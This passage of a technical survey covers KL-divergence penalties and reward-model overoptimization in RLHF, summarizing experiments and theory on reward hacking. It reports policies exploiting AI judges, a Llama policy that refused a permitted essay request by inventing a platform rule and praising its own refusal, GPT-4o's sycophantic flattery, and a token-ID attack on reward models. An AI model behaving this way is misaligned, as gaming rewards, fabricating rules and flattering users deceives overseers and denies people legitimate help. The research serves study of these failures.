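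The penalty thus depends on how improbable the tokens are, regardless of how much they matter to the meaning. Changing the tone of a 400-token reply at 0.05 nats per token adds 20 nats. Changing its verdict from "no" to "yes", where the base policy gave "yes" a 5% chance, adds at most 3 nats for that token. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) derives a similar imbalance for reasoning models. It separates the text of each attempt at a problem, often hundreds of tokens long, from the decisions about the attempts. The penalty on the text grows with its length, while the penalty on a decision stays about the size of a single token's. The text after a changed decision may also have to change, but this often adds little because the base policy already gives that text a high probability once the decision is made.

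Software errors can also remove the penalty. Some programs put the KL estimate in the reward, and others put it in the loss, which gradient descent minimizes directly. If a program differentiates the sampled log ratio as a loss, the resulting adjustments average to zero. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on mathematics problems. With the incorrect estimate, the policy moved furthest for the reward it gained, regardless of β. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that, of the several set-ups it compares, only the plain log ratio in the reward gives an unbiased gradient. A stated value of β is therefore weak evidence of how a model was restrained, and the measured divergence is better evidence.

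Developers tend to choose the penalty coefficient, β, based on the KL divergence it produces. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers picked β in an "ad-hoc way" to reach a range of KL values they considered reasonable, and used 0.02 for most runs. A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling both leaves the best policy unchanged.

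Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β automatically in some experiments, because runs with the same β could end at quite different divergences. Their controller raises β when the current divergence is above a target and lowers it when the divergence is below, by at most 2% per update. They set the target at 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for cheerful writing, in continuations of at most 24 tokens. Such a target acts as a soft limit on KL, and it keeps working if the reward model's scale changes. However, 10 nats is more than the 9.7 needed to raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion behaviour to one half, so even a modest target on a short text allows a large change.

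Moving the reference policy weakens the penalty further. Lambert notes that the reference is usually the instruction-tuned model but can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. If each round of training reaches its best policy and the next round measures distance from there, the factors e^(r/β) multiply. With the same reward model, k rounds at β equal one round at β/k from the original reference. In the three-output example, two rounds at β = 1 would raise the exploit's probability from one in a million to 1.8% and then to 99.7%. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also treats measuring from the previous iteration's policy as effectively weakening the penalty. Retraining the reward model between rounds can stop the compounding if the new comparisons expose the exploit.

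Early stopping also limits how far the policy moves from the base distribution, and it needs no coefficient, but it does not control what changes. Within a few nats of KL divergence, the policy might pick up a useful skill or flattery, depending on which is faster to learn.

All of these methods are limited by their training prompts, because the penalty applies only to the replies the policy writes to them. The InstructGPT team found that performance on some public language tasks got worse despite the penalty, and experimented with a second term that rewards the model for still predicting its pretraining text. There is some evidence that staying close on the training prompts carries over to other prompts. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which divergence on a new task's prompts predicted how much a model forgot of earlier tasks, with an R² of 0.96. That correlation measures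 forgetting, though, and does not show whether a model will behave badly in unfamiliar situations.

### Charging for something else

Stiennon and colleagues describe one purpose of the penalty as keeping the policy where the reward model is reliable, but distance from the base policy is only a proxy for that reliability. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that this makes the right penalty strength hard to find, because the penalty also discourages changes that the reward model could score accurately. They sorted replies generated by policies during RLHF by whether the reward model's training data supported every token. They then tested how often the reward model correctly judged whether each reply was better than the initial model's, treating a stronger model's judgment as correct. The reward model was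 right for 75.91% of supported replies and 58.10% of unsupported ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Their method assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and, for a policy that uses only supported tokens, leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged.

Another option keeps the base policy as the reference but charges much more for rare outputs. The *chi-squared divergence* averages the probability ratio itself where KL divergence averages its logarithm:

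χ²(new ‖ base) = Σ new(x)·( new(x)/base(x) ) − 1

The minimum penalty for changing a behaviour's probability from p to q is now (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). The two columns below are in different units, so the relevant comparison is the order of the rows within each column.

| Change in frequency | Least KL divergence (nats) | Least chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
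| 20% to never | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 10% to 50% | 0.51 | 1.8 |
| 10% to always | 2.3 | 9 |
| One in a billion to 50% | 9.7 | 250 million |

The one-in-a-million behaviour is the smallest change as measured by KL divergence and the second largest as measured by chi-squared. If training subtracts β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the best policy multiplies each output's base probability by (r(x) − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, where λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Huang and colleagues use this linear weighting in their pessimistic alternative to best-of-n. No output becomes more than 1 + range/β times as likely, so the cap grows linearly, not exponentially, with the reward model's error.

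In the three-output example, a chi-squared penalty with β = 0.1 gives the good output 99.99% of the probability and the exploit 0.01%. Under a KL penalty, no β gives the good output more than 24%. Chi-squared does better here because the good output is common under the base model and the exploit is very rare. It would allow flattery with a base probability of 10% as easily as it allowed the good output, and it would suppress a brilliant answer with a base probability of one in a million as strongly as an exploit.

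The chi-squared divergence is also hard to use on long replies. It is always at least e^KL − 1, so it exceeds 22,000 for a policy 10 nats from its base and 10^17 for one 40 nats away. A harmless change of style can produce 40 nats over a long reply. Estimates of the divergence are unreliable in the cases that matter most, because they can depend on outputs that are far more likely under the policy than under the base but appear in few training samples or none.

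## What experiments on overoptimization measured

Best-of-n sampling and the KL penalty limit how far a policy can move from its base. Whether that movement makes outputs better or worse depends on the reward model's errors, and researchers have to measure those errors. They usually do this by optimizing a policy against a proxy reward and tracking the gold reward as the KL divergence grows.

### A large reward model in place of people

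Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the founding experiment at OpenAI and reported it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They could not afford enough human judgements to measure reward at many points, so they replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This gold model compared 100,000 pairs of replies, always preferring the reply it scored higher. The researchers held back a tenth of the comparisons for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The proxies relate to the gold model roughly as an ordinary reward model relates to human labellers, except that the researchers can compute the gold score of any reply.

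The main policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimized it against the proxies by best-of-n sampling, with n up to 60,000, and by reinforcement learning with PPO. They used a KL penalty only in the runs that tested it. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

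One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 sampling with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes, which scored 0.55 on the gold model, higher than the sponge. The gold model is only another reward model, so this higher score may not mean that the pothole answer is better. Single prompts are also too noisy to show a trend, so Gao and colleagues averaged over many.

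### The rise and fall of gold reward

Under both methods the average gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found a simple curve for each method:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·ln d)

Here α and β are coefficients fitted to the data, with different values for each method and reward model. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it.

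Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2β·d, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β·ln d − β, so the peak is at ln d = α/β − 1. Substituting these values of d into the curves gives the rest of the table.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
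| Distance d at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | e^(α/β) |
| KL divergence there, relative to the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

(One figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the position of the maximum.)

Both curves are fairly flat near the top, so a developer who stops at twice the KL divergence at the peak still keeps 83% of the peak gain under best-of-n and 92% under reinforcement learning. Losing the whole gain can also require a very large n. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, or n of about 150, and returns to the starting level only at 16 nats, or n of about 24 million.

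The peak is harder to locate for reinforcement learning, because its position depends exponentially on α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at 20 nats, but lowering β to 0.32 moves it to 70 nats. A developer who trained to 70 nats when the peak was at 20 would lose 30% of the gain available at the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then sampled up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the new results followed the curve. They also tested whether the reinforcement-learning curve extrapolates from small divergences to larger ones, but this was a weaker test because they had already seen the later data when they chose the form. The reinforcement-learning curve probably fails very close to the base policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

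Optimization helped at first, and the decline that followed was gradual. Gao and colleagues warn that these trends may break down in stronger models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs were too weak to do.

### Better reward models and more comparisons

With the policy and the amount of data held constant, β shrank smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size of reward model, so the benefit of a larger one came almost entirely from weaker overoptimization.

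Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which gold reward peaked or the gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. This is mild evidence against the worry that more capable policies exploit a reward model's mistakes faster, but it rests on two policy sizes, both small by current standards.

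Training the proxy reward models on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, they did hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved gold reward substantially, whereas training four times on the same ones made no difference.

Collecting new comparisons during training could help more. Suppose a developer trains in k rounds with a fresh reward model for each, the coefficients stay the same, and the distances d add up. The highest reachable gold reward is then k times as large, at k² times the KL divergence, so four rounds would allow sixteen times the divergence. Gao and colleagues derived the formula behind this but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when k is large. It still suggests that a safe KL budget could depend heavily on the supply of new human judgements.

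They could not describe the effect of data as neatly as the effect of reward-model size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up this problem, and ask how large a KL budget a given number of comparisons can support. In their mathematical model, the gold rewards of all possible replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that learns from M comparisons and stays within K nats of its base then gains at most

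σ·√( 2·min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt.

The K in this bound reflects how much reward a policy can gain with limited divergence when rewards are normally distributed. Best-of-1,000 comes close to this limit, gaining 3.2 standard deviations when its divergence of 5.9 nats allows at most 3.4. The other term reflects how much the developer can learn from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing specific about any other reply, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

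Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget should grow like ln(pM), because the data can't support any further gain from a larger one. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies raising the budget by only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Doubling n adds at most the same amount to the divergence of best-of-n sampling, so twice as many comparisons justify choosing among roughly twice as many samples. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 justifies 6.2 more nats. These figures may be too high, because the procedure that Aouad and colleagues prove comes near the bound has to compare every pair in a small set of replies, so its budget grows by only 0.35 nats per doubling.

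The bound levels off when K becomes too large, whereas gold reward in experiments can fall. The proof uses a reward model that gives each reply its expected gold reward given the data, so extra optimization against it neither helps nor hurts. A trained reward model isn't guaranteed to score replies this way, so extra optimization against it can lower gold reward.

In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each training set, which contained between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. They repeated this with a second method, which reweights the same samples to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty. A curve in √(ln M) explained 97 to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were exact, and about 95 to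 96% when realistic noise reversed about a third of the labels.

The slow growth is well supported, since a straight line in M explained only about half of the variation. The square root is less certain. For the smallest proxy, a curve in plain ln M fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policies, so their results are limited evidence about reinforcement learning at tens of nats. Taken literally, the rule would require more than 10^17 comparisons for a budget of 40 nats, but most of a trained policy's 40 nats may come from changes that have nothing to do with the reward.

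### Why the same divergence means different things

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain in gold reward. Gold reward also began to fall at a much higher KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n.

Best-of-n always selects from the original policy's samples, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy the previous step produced. Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning's KL divergence from the original policy grew roughly as the square of the number of steps. Part of that divergence can come from changes that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score.

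Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimize. Ten nats of best-of-n sampling means picking the best of about 60,000 replies, while ten nats of reinforcement learning can be a mild adjustment, the size Ziegler and colleagues set as a target. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy reward, they looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed more proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked higher.

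A limit on KL divergence that has proved safe for best-of-n doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, and a limit from one training method may not carry over to another. This weakens both the argument that practical training is safe because it stays close to the base policy and the argument that a large divergence proves a policy is overoptimized.

### What the penalty added

To test the KL penalty, Gao and colleagues trained the same policy against a 1.2-billion-parameter proxy with several penalty strengths. At any given divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping an unpenalized run early.

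The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence. This is expected in theory, because the best policy under the penalty earns the most proxy reward possible at its distance from the base model. Gold reward did not rise with it, so the proxy overstated the quality of penalized policies more than that of unpenalized ones.

Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be especially sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, and they mostly used the defaults for PPO. PPO also limits the size of each step, which slows the drift from the base policy even without an explicit penalty. The researchers could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the penalty did.

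A KL penalty that works like early stopping can still protect a developer, as long as training stops near the peak in quality. But proxy reward keeps rising after that peak, so the developer needs another measure of quality to know when to stop. The result also weakens the idea that the penalty steers training toward better changes, since the unpenalized policies were just as good at the same distance from the base distribution.

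Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found even less benefit in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, which used AI judges, language models that score other models' replies. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b served as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges to imitate its 0-to-9 scores, then trained policies against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps. When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first, every policy ended up exploiting its judge. Most policies reached the top score of 9 from their training judge while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed the decline and raised the peak gold score, as larger reward models had done for Gao and colleagues.

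Liu and colleagues then added a KL penalty for one combination, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and their largest direct-scoring judge, a 14-billion-parameter model. They tried coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, as well as no penalty, and saw similar exploitation every time. This range covers the coefficients that Ziegler and colleagues and the InstructGPT team used, although coefficients are not strictly comparable across reward scales.

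The training algorithm may be part of the reason. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, scores several replies to the same prompt (eight in these runs) and rates each one relative to the group's average and spread. When all eight replies score close to 9, a tiny difference between them pushes the policy as hard as a large difference did earlier, so a fixed penalty weighs less against a given gain in score. The sweep covers only one policy and one judge, but it is good evidence that the usual coefficients can fail to prevent exploitation. Because it compares scores at each weight without reporting the divergence that each weight produced, it doesn't show that a strict cap on measured divergence would fail too.

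### When the gold judge is wrong

Liu and colleagues also tested judges that reason in writing before they give a score. Policies trained against these judges kept getting higher scores from the gold judge, which at first looked like a solution. The researchers then read the outputs of the best one, a Llama policy. When a user requested a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, claimed that a platform rule prohibited such essays, invented the text of that rule, and added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers checked 100 outputs by hand and found the same strategy throughout.

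The gold judge gave these refusals high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the strategy. The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated the policy at 89.6%, above Google's Gemini 2.5.

These runs had no KL penalty and came close to the extreme optimum, which practical training never reaches according to the optimistic argument. The outputs earned nearly the highest possible score but were useless to the user. A penalty should suppress such rare replies better than it suppresses flattery, but this remains a guess because Liu and colleagues varied the penalty only with a direct-scoring judge.

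An experiment that uses a synthetic gold score can miss a fall in real quality. If the gold model shares a weakness with the proxy, or has one of its own, the gold score can keep rising while replies get worse. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out errors of this kind, such as labellers choosing replies that only appear to do what they want. The fall in gold reward they measured may therefore understate the fall in real quality.

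### Overoptimization without a reward model

Some developers avoid a separate reward model altogether. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r(x) = β·ln( policy(x) / base(x) ) + a constant for each prompt

Here β is again the penalty coefficient. The policy's own probabilities define an implicit reward, and training adjusts them until that reward fits the human comparisons. Training does not involve sampling replies from the policy or scoring them with a reward model.

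In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs with DPO, even though there is no proxy reward model to query with strange outputs. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β. In place of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

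As the divergence grew, this win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. With looser settings of β, policies often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. They had not yet seen any comparison twice, so memorization of repeated examples can't explain the decline. The decline also remained after correcting for the tendency to write longer summaries.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results well, but a curve with the best-of-n shape fitted them about equally well. The results therefore support a general rise and fall more than they support either exact formula.

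Rafailov and colleagues attribute part of the problem to replies that nobody compared. Suppose the data contain only two comparisons, and reply A beats reply B in one and loses to it in the other. If the base policy favours neither, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy gives A and B equal probability. The policy could give each of them half, or give both almost nothing and put the rest on a third reply, C, that is not in the data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the KL penalty would discourage a shift to C because the policy would start to produce C during training. DPO never samples from the policy, so the shift does not affect its loss.

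IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and the rejected reply, stayed closer to the base policy and overoptimized less than the other two methods. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization. The smallest model drifted furthest and began to decline almost at once, so within this range of sizes, larger models overoptimized less.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

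The sycophantic GPT-4o update described in the first section is the best-known case from a deployed product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it on April 28 because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly off, but that the company launched it because trials with users had gone well. The episode shows that tests based on user approval can miss the damage from a flawed mix of rewards when training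 also rewarded approval. It is weaker evidence about distance from the base model. A small divergence could have produced the flattery, and OpenAI's explanation of the rewards doesn't establish how far the model had moved or whether a stronger KL penalty would have prevented the problem.

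## Why a small KL divergence can still permit bad behaviour

The overoptimization experiments leave open whether a developer who measures a small KL divergence, such as half a nat, can rule out a bad result without reading any outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the developer cannot if extreme errors in the reward are common enough. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to the base policy is a weak safeguard, because that policy only imitates the people whose behaviour the developer trusts.

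### Enormous scores on rare outputs

Kwa and colleagues treat an output's proxy reward as the sum of its gold reward, which they call true utility, and an error. Their results depend on how quickly very high values become rare. In a *light-tailed* distribution, the chance of a value above x shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, e^(−ax), as x grows. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, it shrinks more slowly than every exponential. Human heights are light-tailed and personal fortunes are heavy-tailed, since nobody is a thousand times taller than average but some people are a thousand times richer.

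Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed over the base policy's outputs. Pick a high threshold t, and let a new policy give the outputs that score above t a total probability of c/t. It raises the probability of all these outputs by one factor and lowers the probability of all the others slightly. Each output above the threshold scores more than t, so together they add about (c/t) × t = c or more to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence from the base policy is at most about

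(c/t) · ln( 1/F(t) )

where F(t) is the base policy's chance of exceeding t. With heavy tails, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t. Raising the threshold therefore shrinks the divergence towards zero, while the gain in average proxy reward stays at c or more. Since c can be any number, policies within 0.01 nats of the base policy can have an average proxy reward as high as one likes.

The table sets c = 10 and compares a power law, F(x) = 1/x³, with an exponential distribution, F(x) = e^(−x).

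| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL divergence, power law (nats) | KL divergence, exponential (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the power-law base policy scores above a million once in 10^18 outputs, and the new policy does so once in 100,000. This is a ten-trillion-fold increase, but it has a weight of only 0.001% in the KL average. Under the exponential distribution, high scores become rare too fast for this to work, and no policy can gain 10 points with a KL divergence below 7.6 nats.

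The result also applies to language models. A model builds a text by appending tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any such reweighting of texts, there is a policy that produces it.

In the last row, 99.999% of the replies come from the same distribution as before. If true utility is light-tailed, its average can hardly change at such a small divergence, so users gain almost nothing from the large rise in proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

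The name overstates the result, which is only that the policy ends up no better than its base. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a stricter standard. It measures how far an outcome falls from the value of deploying no agent towards the value of a world unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase is worse than no robot, but it isn't catastrophic. By this standard, a chatbot that produces nonsense once in 100,000 replies isn't catastrophic either.

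However, the same construction applies to harm. If harm from the base policy's outputs is heavy-tailed, a policy with negligible KL divergence from the base policy can do any amount of harm on average. Heavy-tailed harm is more plausible for an agent that controls money or machinery than for a chatbot. Kwa and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that true utility is light-tailed.

### Light tails help if the errors are independent

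Kwa and colleagues also prove that optimizing under a KL penalty can increase utility. If error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the best policy under the penalty reaches any level of utility once the penalty coefficient β is small enough. The reward r is the sum of error and utility, so the factor e^(r/β) in the formula for that policy splits into e^(error/β) × e^(utility/β). Because error and utility are independent, the second factor shifts utility exactly as if utility were the whole reward. The error also rises, but this doesn't reduce utility.

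The tails matter in the same way when a developer keeps only outputs that score above a high threshold. If utility and error are both normal, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, each extra point of proxy reward brings 0.8 points of utility on average. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than utility, a very high score is almost always due to the error, and the average utility of the selected outputs falls back to that of the base policy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) concludes that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score among the top scores even tends to go with a worse result.

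Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n sampling with these standard deviations and n up to 65,536. With normal errors, utility kept rising. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose and then fell, with the decline in most cases starting at an n of about 100 to 1,000. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is heavy enough to make its variance infinite, utility never rose significantly above its starting level.

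Independence is the weak point of the favourable result. In a counterexample from the same paper, utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs within one standard deviation of average utility, and is zero for all others. It averages zero at every level of utility and has light tails. But only mediocre outputs can be overrated, so they take nearly all of the highest scores, and stricter selection never brings average utility above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the selected outputs gather at the upper edge of the mediocre range, which is 1.)

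Real reward models probably have dependent errors too. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this is why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. The features that inflate a reward model's score may also make a reply worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a two-point example in which part of the reward is spurious. The reward looks predictive in the training data, yet KL-penalized training lowers the rate of acceptable outputs.

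### The tails of real reward models

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The Pythia-based model's scores were roughly normally distributed, as were Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

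Random samples seldom reach the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an attack algorithm that searches for token strings with high rewards. The best string it found for Starling scored 2.24, compared with −0.33 for the base model. That string has a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 points of average reward. Keeping only the highest-scoring one in 600,000 of Llama's own texts would produce the same divergence.

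This is good evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not easy to reach for those two models. It is weaker evidence about reward models in general, because the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings and later systems may learn from other kinds of reward, such as trading profits, which are heavy-tailed.

In a further experiment, Kwa and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model by PPO on a proxy reward that they deliberately made heavy-tailed. They treated a reward model's score as true utility and added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often "the" appeared. An automatic controller adjusted the penalty to target a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, the proxy reward passed a billion and the replies were mostly "the".

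Clipping the rewards would have prevented this, as they point out. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of d nats can change the average reward by at most √(d/2), which is 0.012 for the 0.0003 nats in the last row of the table. The bound reaches 1, the full range of the reward, at 2 nats, so it is useful only for policies that stay very close to the base. Clipping can also distort the goal. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

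A second reply is that the theorem proves only that bad policies with high scores exist, and training may never find them. Kwa and colleagues accept this for an ordinary penalty. They think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case true utility might grow too. Also, a run with two million samples will almost certainly never include a one-in-10^18 output, so training has to approach it through a series of less extreme outputs, each scoring higher than the last. The bonus for "the" created such a path because every additional "the" raised the reward.

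They are more worried about a cap on KL divergence, or a controller that targets a fixed value. Suppose a policy already earns a huge proxy reward from occasional hacks. It can make those hacks score even higher if it frees some of its KL budget, either by hacking less often or by lowering the quality of its ordinary replies. Lowering quality loses far less proxy reward, so they expect utility to fall back to about the base level. This is an informal argument from a toy model, but it applies to the kind of controller that Ziegler and colleagues used.

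Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked despite flawed rewards. The penalty can still help, and Xu and colleagues found that policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. But if RLHF has worked partly because today's reward models happen to have light tails, a developer who changes the source of the reward could lose that protection while keeping the same β.

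### Penalties that respond to extreme increases

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, answer the theorem by replacing the KL divergence with the *Rényi divergence* of order α:

D_α(new ‖ base) = ln( Σ new(x)·( new(x)/base(x) )^(α−1) ) / (α − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2, it is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. As α grows without bound, it approaches the logarithm of the largest factor by which any output's probability increases. Best-of-n sampling limits this logarithm to at most ln n.

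Order 2 is enough to block the construction in the table, because the gain in average reward is at most σ·√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base policy and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. For the power law in the table, σ is finite, so a fixed limit on χ² also limits the gain. The policy in the last row has a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

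Zhang and colleagues prove a limit of this kind for every order above 1, for rewards whose tails shrink like e^(−x^θ) with any positive θ. This class includes many heavy-tailed rewards but none with power-law tails. They also show that under such tails the proxy reward of best-of-n sampling grows only slowly with n, so it can't rise sharply as it can under a KL penalty. But these limits apply to the proxy reward, and the utility of best-of-n outputs can still fall back to the base level, as the earlier simulation showed.

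The experiments made rewards heavy-tailed by raising scores to a power of 6, 8 or 10, which preserves the ranking of the outputs. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained with GRPO, and a stronger reward model provided the gold reward. Gold reward rose at first under both kinds of penalty, then collapsed with the KL penalty and levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

A second experiment used an attack that passes a policy's token IDs directly to a reward model with a different vocabulary, where nonsense can earn very high scores. The trained policy's rewards became heavy-tailed without any artificial transformation, more so under the KL penalty than under the Rényi penalties. This shows that exploitation can itself produce extreme scores, although the theorem by Kwa and colleagues concerns the tail of the reward distribution under the base policy.

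Both experiments kept β at 1 for all orders. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the same β restrains the policy more strongly, which may explain some of the benefit. The heavy-tailed case remains unresolved for the KL penalty itself. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for learning from a flawed reward, but assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

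### Staying close to an imitator

Bounding the reward does not answer the objection that Cohen and colleagues raise, because their theorem already assumes a utility between 0 and 1. Their concern is the base policy. A developer may trust that the people who wrote the training data would never do certain terrible things, but can measure KL divergence only from a model that predicts those people.

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to an imitator that closely matches trusted people and still be far from those people. Suppose the trusted people would never wire money to a stranger, and the imitator gives this action a probability of 1 in 1,000. The KL divergence of the people from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. A policy that wires the money half the time is 2.8 nats from the imitator but infinitely far from the people, because they would never do it.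 Pretraining doesn't correct this, since it penalizes a model heavily for giving very low probability to things people do, but only slightly for giving a small probability to things they never do.

A careful predictor also has good reason to leave such gaps. Cohen and colleagues analyse *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal predictor that considers every computer program that could be generating the data. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length), so a program one bit longer gets half the weight. The predictor then updates the weights by how well each program predicts the data.

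Any program that predicts the trusted people well can be given an extra instruction to switch, the first time event E happens, to a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. Until E happens, the original and altered programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. If the extra instruction takes Δ bits, the altered program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. This holds for every program, so the imitator gives the switch a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ) when E occurs. An optimizer can make the switch certain by adding at most Δ·ln 2 nats of KL divergence, or 0.69 nats per bit, and then follow the altered program's predictions without adding any more.

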